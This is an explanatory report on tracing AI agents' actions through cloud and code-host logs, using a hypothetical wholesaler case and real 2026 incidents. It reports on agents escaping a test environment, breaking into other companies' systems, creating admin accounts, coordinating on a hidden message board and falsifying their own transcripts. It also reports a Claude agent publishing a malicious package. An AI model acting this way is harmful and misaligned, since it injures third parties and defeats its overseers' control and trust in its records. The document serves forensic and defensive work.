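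A list of resources doesn't provide enough evidence to determine who is answerable for them. Hu and colleagues consider both a party's causal contribution and what a reasonably informed person in that role should have foreseen. Owen could have read in the pull request that the function would create an access key, so his approval makes him more responsible than it would if the code had fetched that instruction later from a website. Ruth and the wholesaler are still partly responsible for the work they delegated, since under W3C's definition whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for its outcome. Hu and colleagues assign any remaining responsibility to institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap but failed to do so.

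### How complete is the list?

Even a careful forward search finds only what the logs contain, and the most common limit is how far back they go. CloudTrail's built-in history covers 90 days, and GitHub shows 180 days of its audit log. If the wholesaler begins its investigation on 1 September, 182 days after the function appeared on 3 March, neither log will still cover that day. The commit and the function will still exist, but unless the company kept its own copy of the log, the entry that connected the function to run 8841 will be gone.

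A gap in the middle of the chain is particularly harmful to a forward search, because the search misses everything beyond it. CloudTrail may have an entry for a bucket that a function created, but a search that never reaches the function won't find the bucket. It therefore helps to also list the resources that exist now and trace each unexplained one backwards.

The search also misses any account or region whose logs the company doesn't collect or check. An agent with enough permissions may have created resources in a region that the company never uses. Resources at outside services are even harder to find. If S-417's code had opened an account with another hosting company, the wholesaler's logs might show only a network connection, or nothing. An outside service can also act on the wholesaler's systems, for instance by starting a pipeline, and that run would seem unconnected to the agent.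 King and colleagues warn that an attacker can deliberately break a chain by going through a computer that keeps no logs.

Someone may also have altered the logs. With *vCause*, an investigator can check that a cloud service has returned every event connected to the starting point, without downloading the whole log. The system produced a proof for a 100,000-node result in 49 milliseconds. But the proof covers only logged events, so it can't reveal a region where nobody turned logging on.

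Two separate inventories can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose the wholesaler looks for every existing resource that its agents created this year. Tags find 80, logs find 90, and 72 are on both lists. Together, the lists contain

80 + 90 − 72 = 98 resources.

Of the 90 resources in the logs, the tags found 72, or 80%. If the tags found the same share of all the resources, their 80 are 80% of the total, which is therefore

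80 × 90 ÷ 72 = 100.

So the company has probably missed about two resources. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Chance alone could put the estimate off by a few resources either way, so the total could plausibly be 103.

The larger uncertainty comes from assuming that the two inventories miss resources independently, because they often miss the same ones. An account the company has forgotten probably has neither tags nor collected logs. If it contains 40 more of the agents' resources, the two lists and the estimate of 100 don't change, but the true total is 140 and the company has missed 42. In general, the estimate is too low if resources that are hard to find one way are also hard to find the other way.

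AWS's `aws:createdBy` tag would be an especially bad choice for the first inventory because it comes from CloudTrail. The tags and the logs would list almost the same resources even if both had missed many others, which would make the estimate too low. Failing to match resources that appear in both lists makes the estimate too high. If the company fails to recognise 4 of the 72 shared resources because the lists use different names for them, the estimate rises from 100 to about 106.

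A better second inventory comes from a source that doesn't depend on the company's tags or logging, such as the provider's bill. The bill can show charges in a region nobody was watching. It won't show access keys, which cost nothing, so the company has to list those separately in each account.

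## What can be set up in advance so that the origin stays on record?

A company can keep an agent session on record by copying the session's identifier, at every hand-off, into a field that the next log preserves. The identifier can go into a role, token, message, tag or build record, but each of these covers only some hand-offs. In the wholesaler's case, none of them carries the identifier through the nightly scheduled run unless someone has stored it with the function beforehand.

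### Separate roles and compulsory source identity

The easiest measure is to give each agent its own role. If only `coding-agent` can use `agent-role`, every request under that role came from the agent or from someone with its credentials. The program that launches the agent can supply the session number as the session name, and the pipeline can do the same with its run number. AWS lets an administrator test session names in a trust policy, so `deploy-prod` could reject the default name `GitHubActions`. That would catch a workflow whose author forgot the run number, but AWS still couldn't check whether 8841 was the correct run number.

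A company can also create a role for each session's work. Suppose the wholesaler names the function's role `export-S-417` instead of `export-role`. Lambda would assume that role every night, so the session number would appear in each log entry with no extra code in the function. But the company would have many more roles to review and delete. The name could also become misleading, because it would still refer to S-417 if Ruth later rewrote the function.

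For roles that an agent assumes itself, an administrator can make source identity compulsory. This is the AWS field that persists from one role to the next. The trust policy needs a condition like this one, shortened here:

```
"Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:SetSourceIdentity"],
"Condition": { "StringLike": { "sts:SourceIdentity": "S-*" } }
```

AWS then refuses the role to any caller whose source identity is missing or doesn't begin with `S-`. Before AWS introduced this field in 2021, customers had to build a system of functions and a database to compare access keys across logs and find out who was behind a role session, according to AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity*.

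The condition above checks only the form of the value, not whether it is the right session number. An example policy from AWS is stricter and lets a user assume a role only if the source identity matches the user's own name. For agents, the company can allow only the launching program to set the value.

Requiring a source identity has some drawbacks. In AWS's web console, people can't switch to a role that requires one, so they have to use the command line or write a program. If the company's sign-in system sends a source identity, every role connected to that system needs an extra permission, or logins to that role fail. AWS suggests testing the change outside production and giving users a deadline.

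The wholesaler also couldn't apply the rule directly to `deploy-prod`, because GitHub's login token contains no source identity and AWS would refuse every deployment. The pipeline could instead sign in to a small entry role first and supply a source identity when it moves on to `deploy-prod`. One run may deploy the work of several agent sessions, but the field holds only a single short value. The run number is a better choice for that value because it leads to all of the commits.

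### Tokens that list each delegate

A token can record several parties in order. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way for software to trade one token for another, often cited by its number, RFC 8693. The new token can include an `act` claim, short for actor, which identifies whoever is acting for the token's subject. One `act` claim can contain another. If Ruth gave a task to session S-602, which passed part of it to a child agent, the child's decoded token might contain this:

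```
{
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": {
    "sub": "child-a",
    "act": { "sub": "S-602" }
  }
}
```

The subject is Ruth, the outermost actor is the child agent making the request, and the innermost is S-602, the earliest actor. A service that logs these claims records the whole chain in one entry.

If the authorization server signs the token, the child can't remove S-602 from it without invalidating the signature. But the server can leave S-602 out, because Jones and colleagues let it decide whether to issue a token that identifies several parties. If the child presents only Ruth's token, the result is impersonation, and the service receiving the new token can't distinguish the child from Ruth.

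The standard also requires a service to base its access decision on the token's main claims and the current actor, while earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The exchange does not link the two tokens afterwards, so the child's token may keep working if the company cancels S-602's token.

Nested claims suit hand-offs where one service calls another and both accept tokens from the same server. They would probably not help with the wholesaler's login to AWS, because CloudTrail's login entry omits most of the token's claims. Using them requires an extra token exchange at each hand-off and changes to every service that should log the claims.

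Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the actor chain over several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part of it. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently. Until companies agree on common rules, a chain that crosses from one company to another may lose its earlier entries.

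### Transaction tokens

Within a single company's systems, one token can accompany a request through every service that handles it. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe how this works:

1. A request arrives at the company's outer service with an ordinary access token.
2. The outer service exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which the company's token service signs. It contains the subject, the purpose of the request and a unique identifier, `txn`.
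3. Each internal service checks the signature and the expiry time, then sends the token on unchanged with its own calls.
4. If the services log `txn`, an investigator can search for that value and find every step.

An internal service cannot alter the token unnoticed, but it can fail to log the identifier. Services must not log the complete token, because someone who read the log could reuse the token. They can instead log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature.

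A transaction token lasts for minutes at most (six in the sample from Tulshibagwale and colleagues) and works only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. The wholesaler's token therefore couldn't pass through GitHub and AWS, and it would expire long before two in the morning. A scheduled job can request another transaction token, but that token has a new `txn`. The job can include details such as `S-417` in its request if whoever set up the schedule stored that number with the schedule.

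According to Raut (2026), *OAuth Transaction Tokens Best Current Practice*, a deployment involves designing the token service, limiting token size, passing tokens on, validating them and monitoring the whole system. That is a lot of work for a wholesaler with one export function, but more reasonable for a company whose agents call hundreds of internal services.

The transaction tokens specification is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Tulshibagwale and colleagues released the eleventh revision on 30 July 2026. The working group had reached consensus on the text and planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December.

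### Proposals made for agents

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding the originating agent, the current agent and a count of hand-offs to transaction tokens. Whenever one agent passes work to another, the token service would issue a replacement token that updates the current agent and the count but keeps the subject and the original `act` claim. If S-602's child started a further agent, the third agent's token would still identify S-602 as the origin, although these fields alone wouldn't identify the child. This was an individual proposal with no working group behind it, and was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

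*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a broader proposal with more support. It recommends applying existing software identity standards and OAuth to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Its co-authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group on software identity has adopted the draft and, since September, has continued it under a new name.

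The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it asked companies how they identify, authorize and audit agents, and how they ensure that nobody can later deny an action (NIST, 2026). According to Identiverse's description of the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and a demonstration project is planned. A company that wants traceable agents in 2026 therefore has to combine measures itself. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which every important action can be reliably traced to a person, stays within the limits of what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards.

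### Identifiers in messages

Trace Context, a W3C standard, puts an identifier in a header of each message between services:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The long value is the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the chain. The next value identifies the step that sent the message, and the last two digits can show whether the sender recorded that step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for collecting traces, handles the header for many programs. It reads the trace ID, records the new step with the sender's step as its parent, and copies the trace ID into any further messages. A second header, called baggage, can hold a readable label such as `agent.session=S-417`.

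This works for direct calls between services, and for queues if the sending program attaches the header to each message. A step can link to several earlier steps, so a function that receives ten messages at once can record all ten as possible causes. The schedule breaks the chain again, because the timer has no message from S-417 to pass on.

A matching trace ID shows that, according to the sender, two steps belong to the same piece of work. It doesn't show that S-417 was authorized to take them, because nobody signs the header and the receiving service doesn't check S-417's permissions. Any program that has seen the trace ID can copy it into an unrelated request, and any program can drop it. If a request to create an access key arrived with S-417's trace ID but Ruth's credentials, AWS would use Ruth's permissions to decide whether to allow it. The investigator would still need other evidence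 that S-417 was involved.

CloudTrail has no standard field for the trace ID, so the company has to link the trace to the log itself. AWS returns a request ID with each response and records it in CloudTrail as `requestID`. If the function's trace stores that ID, the company can match the trace to the exact log entry. The company also has to add OpenTelemetry to each program and make sure that baggage with internal details isn't sent to other companies' services.

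### Compulsory and inherited tags

A tag on the resource itself can lead an investigator to the session even after the logs have expired. AWS policies can refuse a request to create a resource if it lacks a particular tag:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "lambda:CreateFunction",
"Condition": { "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/agent-session": "true" } }
```

`Null` with the value `true` means the tag is absent. The policy applies to any principal in its scope, including a pipeline or another function, so it can cover hand-offs that source identity can't. But whoever sends the request chooses the tag's value, and a program could satisfy the policy with `agent-session=none`. Anyone with permission to edit tags could also change the value later, unless another policy protects it.

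Inheritance reduces the chance of forgetting a tag. CloudFormation copies a stack's tags to the resources in the stack that support them, and Terraform can apply default tags to everything in a configuration. But the wholesaler shouldn't use the current agent session as a default tag. If S-530 changed one timeout in the same configuration, the next run would relabel the older resources with S-530. The session number should go in the block that defines the function, where it stays until someone edits that block. Resources that the function creates at night aren't in the configuration, so they don't inherit its tags.

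Tags can also make the log easier to search. AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys* describes an option that adds selected tags to log entries. The option works only in an event data store, a separate searchable collection of CloudTrail entries, and not in the built-in history or the log files that CloudTrail delivers to storage. Changes to existing tags can take a while to appear for some services, including Lambda and S3, but tags set when a resource is created normally appear at once.

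Access keys can't have tags. With the enrichment option, the entry for `AKIALEDGER01` could show the tags on `ledger-reader`, the account that the key belongs to, but those tags describe the accountants' access, not the function that made the key. AWS can also add source identity and similar values to entries, but its list of supported services omits IAM, which creates the keys.

### Signed build records

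A signed build record ties a finished piece of software to its source code and to the system that built it. In-toto, an open framework, defines a format for such records, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain and how well the build system must protect it. Simplified, the record for the wholesaler's function might contain:

```
subject:     nightly-export.zip, sha256 9ac4...
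source:      wholesaler/orders, commit 7be1f02
builder:     GitHub Actions
invocation:  run 8841, attempt 1
```

An investigator can compute the hash of the code now in Lambda and look for a record with the same hash. Lambda writes its hashes in a different notation, so they need converting first. The record gives the run and the commit, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on timestamps to find them. For the function with three authors, this check would also have shown that the code Ruth uploaded in May didn't come from the pipeline, because no record would match it.

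At SLSA's higher levels, the build system signs the record and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps. An agent that edits the workflow file can change what the pipeline builds, but it can't sign a false record of the source. The record may still be missing if nobody requires one, so the company has to refuse to deploy code without a valid record. That adds a check to every release and gets in the way of urgent manual fixes.

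Build records only link a commit to the deployed code. They don't list the buckets or keys that the code creates when it runs, and they identify the commit but not the agent session. The wholesaler would still need pull request 57 to connect commit `7be1f02` to session S-417.

### Keeping S-417 on the access key

The wholesaler can combine a few of these measures so that the log entry for the access key shows the agent session:

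| Step | Where the log or resource shows the origin | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| S-417 commits the code | The commit's trailer and GitHub's audit log | GitHub adds it |
| The pipeline signs in to AWS | Run 8841, in the session name | The workflow file supplies it |
| The run creates the function | `S-417`, in the function's tag and its role's name | **The pipeline copies it deliberately** |
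| The function creates the bucket | `S-417`, in the role's name | AWS records the role |
| The function creates the access key | `S-417`, in the role's name | AWS records the role |

The entry for the key would then contain this principal:

```
"eventName": "CreateAccessKey",
"userIdentity": {
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/export-S-417/nightly-export"
}
```

In the third step, the session number has to be copied deliberately because no AWS or GitHub mechanism carries it from a pull request into a function's definition. The pipeline can look up the pull request, read the session number from GitHub's record, and stop the deployment if the tag or the role's name doesn't match. If the agent supplies the number, the pipeline should check it, since the agent could write another session's number. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the check, so the company should keep that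 part of the workflow in a repository the agent can't access.

For something as sensitive as an access key, the wholesaler might want AWS to refuse any request without an origin. It could move the permission to create keys from `export-S-417` to a second role, `key-maker`, which can be assumed only with a source identity. Every night, the function's code would then have to copy `S-417` from its settings into its request to assume `key-maker`. If the code left it out, the job would fail without creating a key. A policy on `export-S-417` could allow only the value `S-417`, so the code couldn't supply another session's number.

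These measures don't mark later use of the key. Anyone who uses it appears in the log as `ledger-reader`, so the investigator still needs the entry for the key's creation. The built-in histories expire, so the company should keep its own copies of both logs.

### The cost of recording everything

A company could avoid choosing between measures by recording every step of every agent in full. The usual objection is that such a record would be too large to keep and too slow to search. Agent traces grow quickly because each request to the model may repeat much of the conversation so far. Suppose a company runs 200 agent sessions a day, each with 400 steps, and a full record of one step takes 100 kilobytes:

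200 × 400 × 100 KB = 8 GB a day, or about 2.9 TB a year.

Many companies can afford to store that much data. Searching it is harder, and so is protecting it, because the full text of the steps may include passwords and customers' details.

One way to store less is to record high-risk actions in full and summarize the rest. High-risk actions would include creating keys, roles, schedules and other agents, and changing a pipeline. If 2% of the steps are high-risk and each summary takes half a kilobyte, the same company would store about 0.2 GB a day, a fortieth of what full records would take.

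The weakness of this reply is that someone has to decide in advance what counts as high-risk. When S-417 wrote the code for `nightly-export`, its trace would have shown an ordinary file edit, which became dangerous only when the function ran. A summary therefore has to keep every value that can serve as a join key: the session, the time, the parent agent, the commit, the request ID and the name of anything the step created or changed. It can replace the conversation with a hash, which takes little space and lets an investigator check a copy found elsewhere, such as on a developer's laptop.

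Random sampling is a poor substitute for summaries. Companies often use OpenTelemetry to find slow services, and keeping one trace in a hundred can be enough for that. At that rate, the company would have a 99% chance of losing the trace of S-417.

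## What have investigations of real agent incidents reconstructed?

Investigators of agent incidents in 2026 reconstructed much of what the agents did, in some cases command by command. They worked mainly from transcripts and other records of the agents' activity, and used platform logs to confirm the effects. Connecting an effect to an agent often required a second organisation's records. In the largest case, the two companies involved did not realise until a week after the intrusion ended that they were probably investigating the same events.

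The agents in these cases got into systems without permission, whereas the code from the wholesaler's session S-417 went through review and the company's own pipeline. But as in the wholesaler's case, the investigators had to join records that different systems kept under different identities.

### An action log from someone else's sandbox

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents read the log, build a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its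 own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, but it didn't reveal which model had driven the attack.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Most of this detail came from outside Hugging Face, because the agents had taken over a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that belonged to another cloud company's customer and used it as their base. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. It matched these logs to individual commands, then correlated the commands with its own logs.

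The sandbox logs recorded what the agents sent, and Hugging Face's logs recorded how its systems responded. With only its own logs, the company would have seen the effects but had to guess at many of the instructions. Few victims could count on getting the sandbox logs, though. The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions that were recovered, because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs and could decipher most of the encrypted material in them.

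### How the two companies matched their incidents

The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether an AI can exploit software vulnerabilities, and the agents had got out of their test environment. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives dates that show how long the two investigations ran separately:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July | The known activity at Hugging Face ends |
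| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual requests by roles belonging to its internal package store |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face again |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' involvement |

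The alert on 19 July led OpenAI to an ExploitGym run, but nothing about it suggested a connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI found the connection through an account at an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found there. It also reported that its own investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account.

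Even an exact match between credentials doesn't prove that the same attacker used them. The agents had started with Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed online, so other people could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname and the storage account were much stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use either.

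OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to the same benchmark before, on 27 June, when responders linked an alert about network scanning to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. So OpenAI could already trace the alert to the agents in June, but it didn't recognise how serious the activity was.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so agreement between the two companies' accounts is weaker confirmation than if each had worked alone.

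### What the agents left behind

According to OpenAI's report, its responders terminated six pods and deleted 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July, all of which agents had created. They also disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

According to OpenAI's timeline, pods and volumes that the agents had created disappeared at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. An inventory taken after that would have missed them, so only a log or transcript could show that they had existed.

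The agents had also used stolen credentials to create load balancers (which pass internet traffic to servers) in OpenAI's cloud account. An investigator trying to trace a load balancer would therefore probably have identified one of OpenAI's own systems as its creator.

Similarly, many test workloads shared one credential for the package store until OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, so the credential didn't show which agent was using it.

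In one case, leftover files were the only link between two groups of agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model found files that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents hadn't started the later ones or given them an identity, so a backward search from the later agents' access would have to go through those files to reach the earlier agents.

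The incident also included a pipeline hand-off on 13 July, when agents opened a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private repositories and triggered its automated workflow. According to OpenAI, the workflow sent a network signal, and the pull request never reached the main branch. If the workflow had created a server instead, the server's log entry would probably have identified the workflow, as with the wholesaler's `deploy-prod`.

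### Matching messages to agents

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they depended on the data OpenAI gave them.

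The investigators had two main sources. The first was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The second was a copy of over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that agents had improvised inside the package store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

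To find out who wrote a message, the researchers searched the transcripts for the action that posted it. They also used this method to measure how complete their data was, which few investigations of agents have done. They searched for the origins of 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most transcripts had small gaps, so the researchers estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity.

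This check can't detect everything that was missing, because it starts from messages on the main board and some agents also communicated elsewhere, for example by sharing files through outside services. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the researchers had to reconstruct the time of each action.

One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received an assignment that came from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%. The coordinator gave out work only as text, so its link to each recipient depends on the messages, not on a shared credential. An agent that received an assignment may not have carried it out.

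The agents chose their own names on the board, and Wijk and colleagues at first mistook the coordinator's name, which began with "PHASEONE", for a phase of a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit. Another important agent's name began the same way. A name an agent makes up can be a useful join key, but an investigator has to check that it refers to only one agent throughout.

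OpenAI's choice of data also limited what the researchers could find. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that set's limitations, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main message board, some of which were already in the first set. An agent that joined the attack without using that board could still be missing from the data. OpenAI also set the period to investigate, which ended on 13 July, so the researchers didn't examine the activity of 19 July.

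### A search through 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done anything similar without anyone noticing. Anthropic had no known victim to start from, so it searched forward from its test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

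Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Their logs may well have contained traces of it, but nobody had a reason to look for them, so in these cases the investigation had to start from the agent's side.

The first review relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed.

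The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a limited test of whether the search would find an unknown one. The second stage also depended on a model's judgement, and Claude could review only what the first scan had flagged.

One incident shows that the effects of an agent's actions can continue on other people's machines. Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems belonging to other organisations downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that test new packages automatically. Claude hadn't chosen these companies as targets. It later entered the systems of one of them, a company that Anthropic says Claude hadn't known existed.

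Each of those systems ran the package under its own identity, so a local log would show an ordinary installation. To connect that installation to the agent, an investigator needs the package's name and the transcript of the run that published it. PyPI's systems removed the package automatically, but that doesn't remove copies already installed on other machines. If the package had created an account or a scheduled job on one of them, only that machine's owner could have found and deleted it.

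### Records that an agent can write

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained parts that agents had falsified. The cases they found were small and obvious, so the true share could be higher if they missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records, so an investigator would need to know which record is safe before relying on it.

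A transcript that an agent can alter therefore can't establish whether a command ran without a record from another system. It can still help explain an action that CloudTrail confirms, since CloudTrail doesn't record the reason for it.

An agent's stated reasons need checking too. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, an explanation that matched Claude's written reasoning. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. In the PyPI case, Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model the responses that Claude had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Claude had clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1% of them.

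Using AI to read the records adds another source of error. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of their analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without AI. Their findings are more reliable where a person could check them against the original messages than where they rest on an AI's summary of a long transcript.

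### Eight AWS identities over 16 days

AWS writes the entries in CloudTrail, so an agent that attacks an AWS customer can't normally invent or edit them. In November 2026, Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* used CloudTrail to describe an intrusion by human attackers who used an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI. The record covers eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. The 56 calls in the title came about 2.5 milliseconds apart on average, which is too fast for a person typing commands.

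In an intrusion like this, a logged key ID can directly link two identities if the attacker used the first to assume a role or create a key. If the attacker instead found the second identity's key in a file, the investigator may have to infer the link from other signs, such as a shared network address or the same unusual series of requests. Tracing all eight identities also requires logs from all four accounts.

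The speed of the calls is good evidence that a program sent them, but it doesn't identify the model, the agent session or the person behind it. Those details would be in the attacker's own records, which investigators rarely see. In November, however, *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described one AI-run attack from both the operator's and the victim's sides, because the operator's logs had leaked. Investigators with both sets of records can compare what the operator's agent tried to do with what happened on the victim's systems, much as Hugging Face did with the sandbox logs.

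### Which links were exact?

The table applies the same distinction between exact and inferred links to all of these cases.

| Link | What joined the records | Certainty | Outside records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's incident to OpenAI's | Two credentials, a hostname and a storage account | Exact values, convincing in combination | Each company needed the other's |
| Commands in the sandbox to effects at Hugging Face | Correlation with platform logs | Inferred, at least in part | The agents' logs from the sandbox |
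| A message to the agent that posted it | The posting action in a transcript | Nearly exact if the text is distinctive | None for OpenAI |
| The coordinating agent to those it gave work to | Assignments passed on in messages | Inferred | None for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's agent to the systems that ran its package | The package | Exact for the package, less certain for the full list of systems | PyPI's and the system owners' |
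| One AWS identity to the next | A key ID, or similar behaviour | Exact or inferred, depending on how the attacker moved | The logs of all four accounts |

The link between the two companies was among the easiest to confirm. Once OpenAI had found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face, it only required comparing a few values. The links between agents were harder to confirm, even though OpenAI held nearly all the records. The researchers had to interpret thousands of messages to establish which agents had given work to which others, and many of the messages were in a shorthand the agents had invented.
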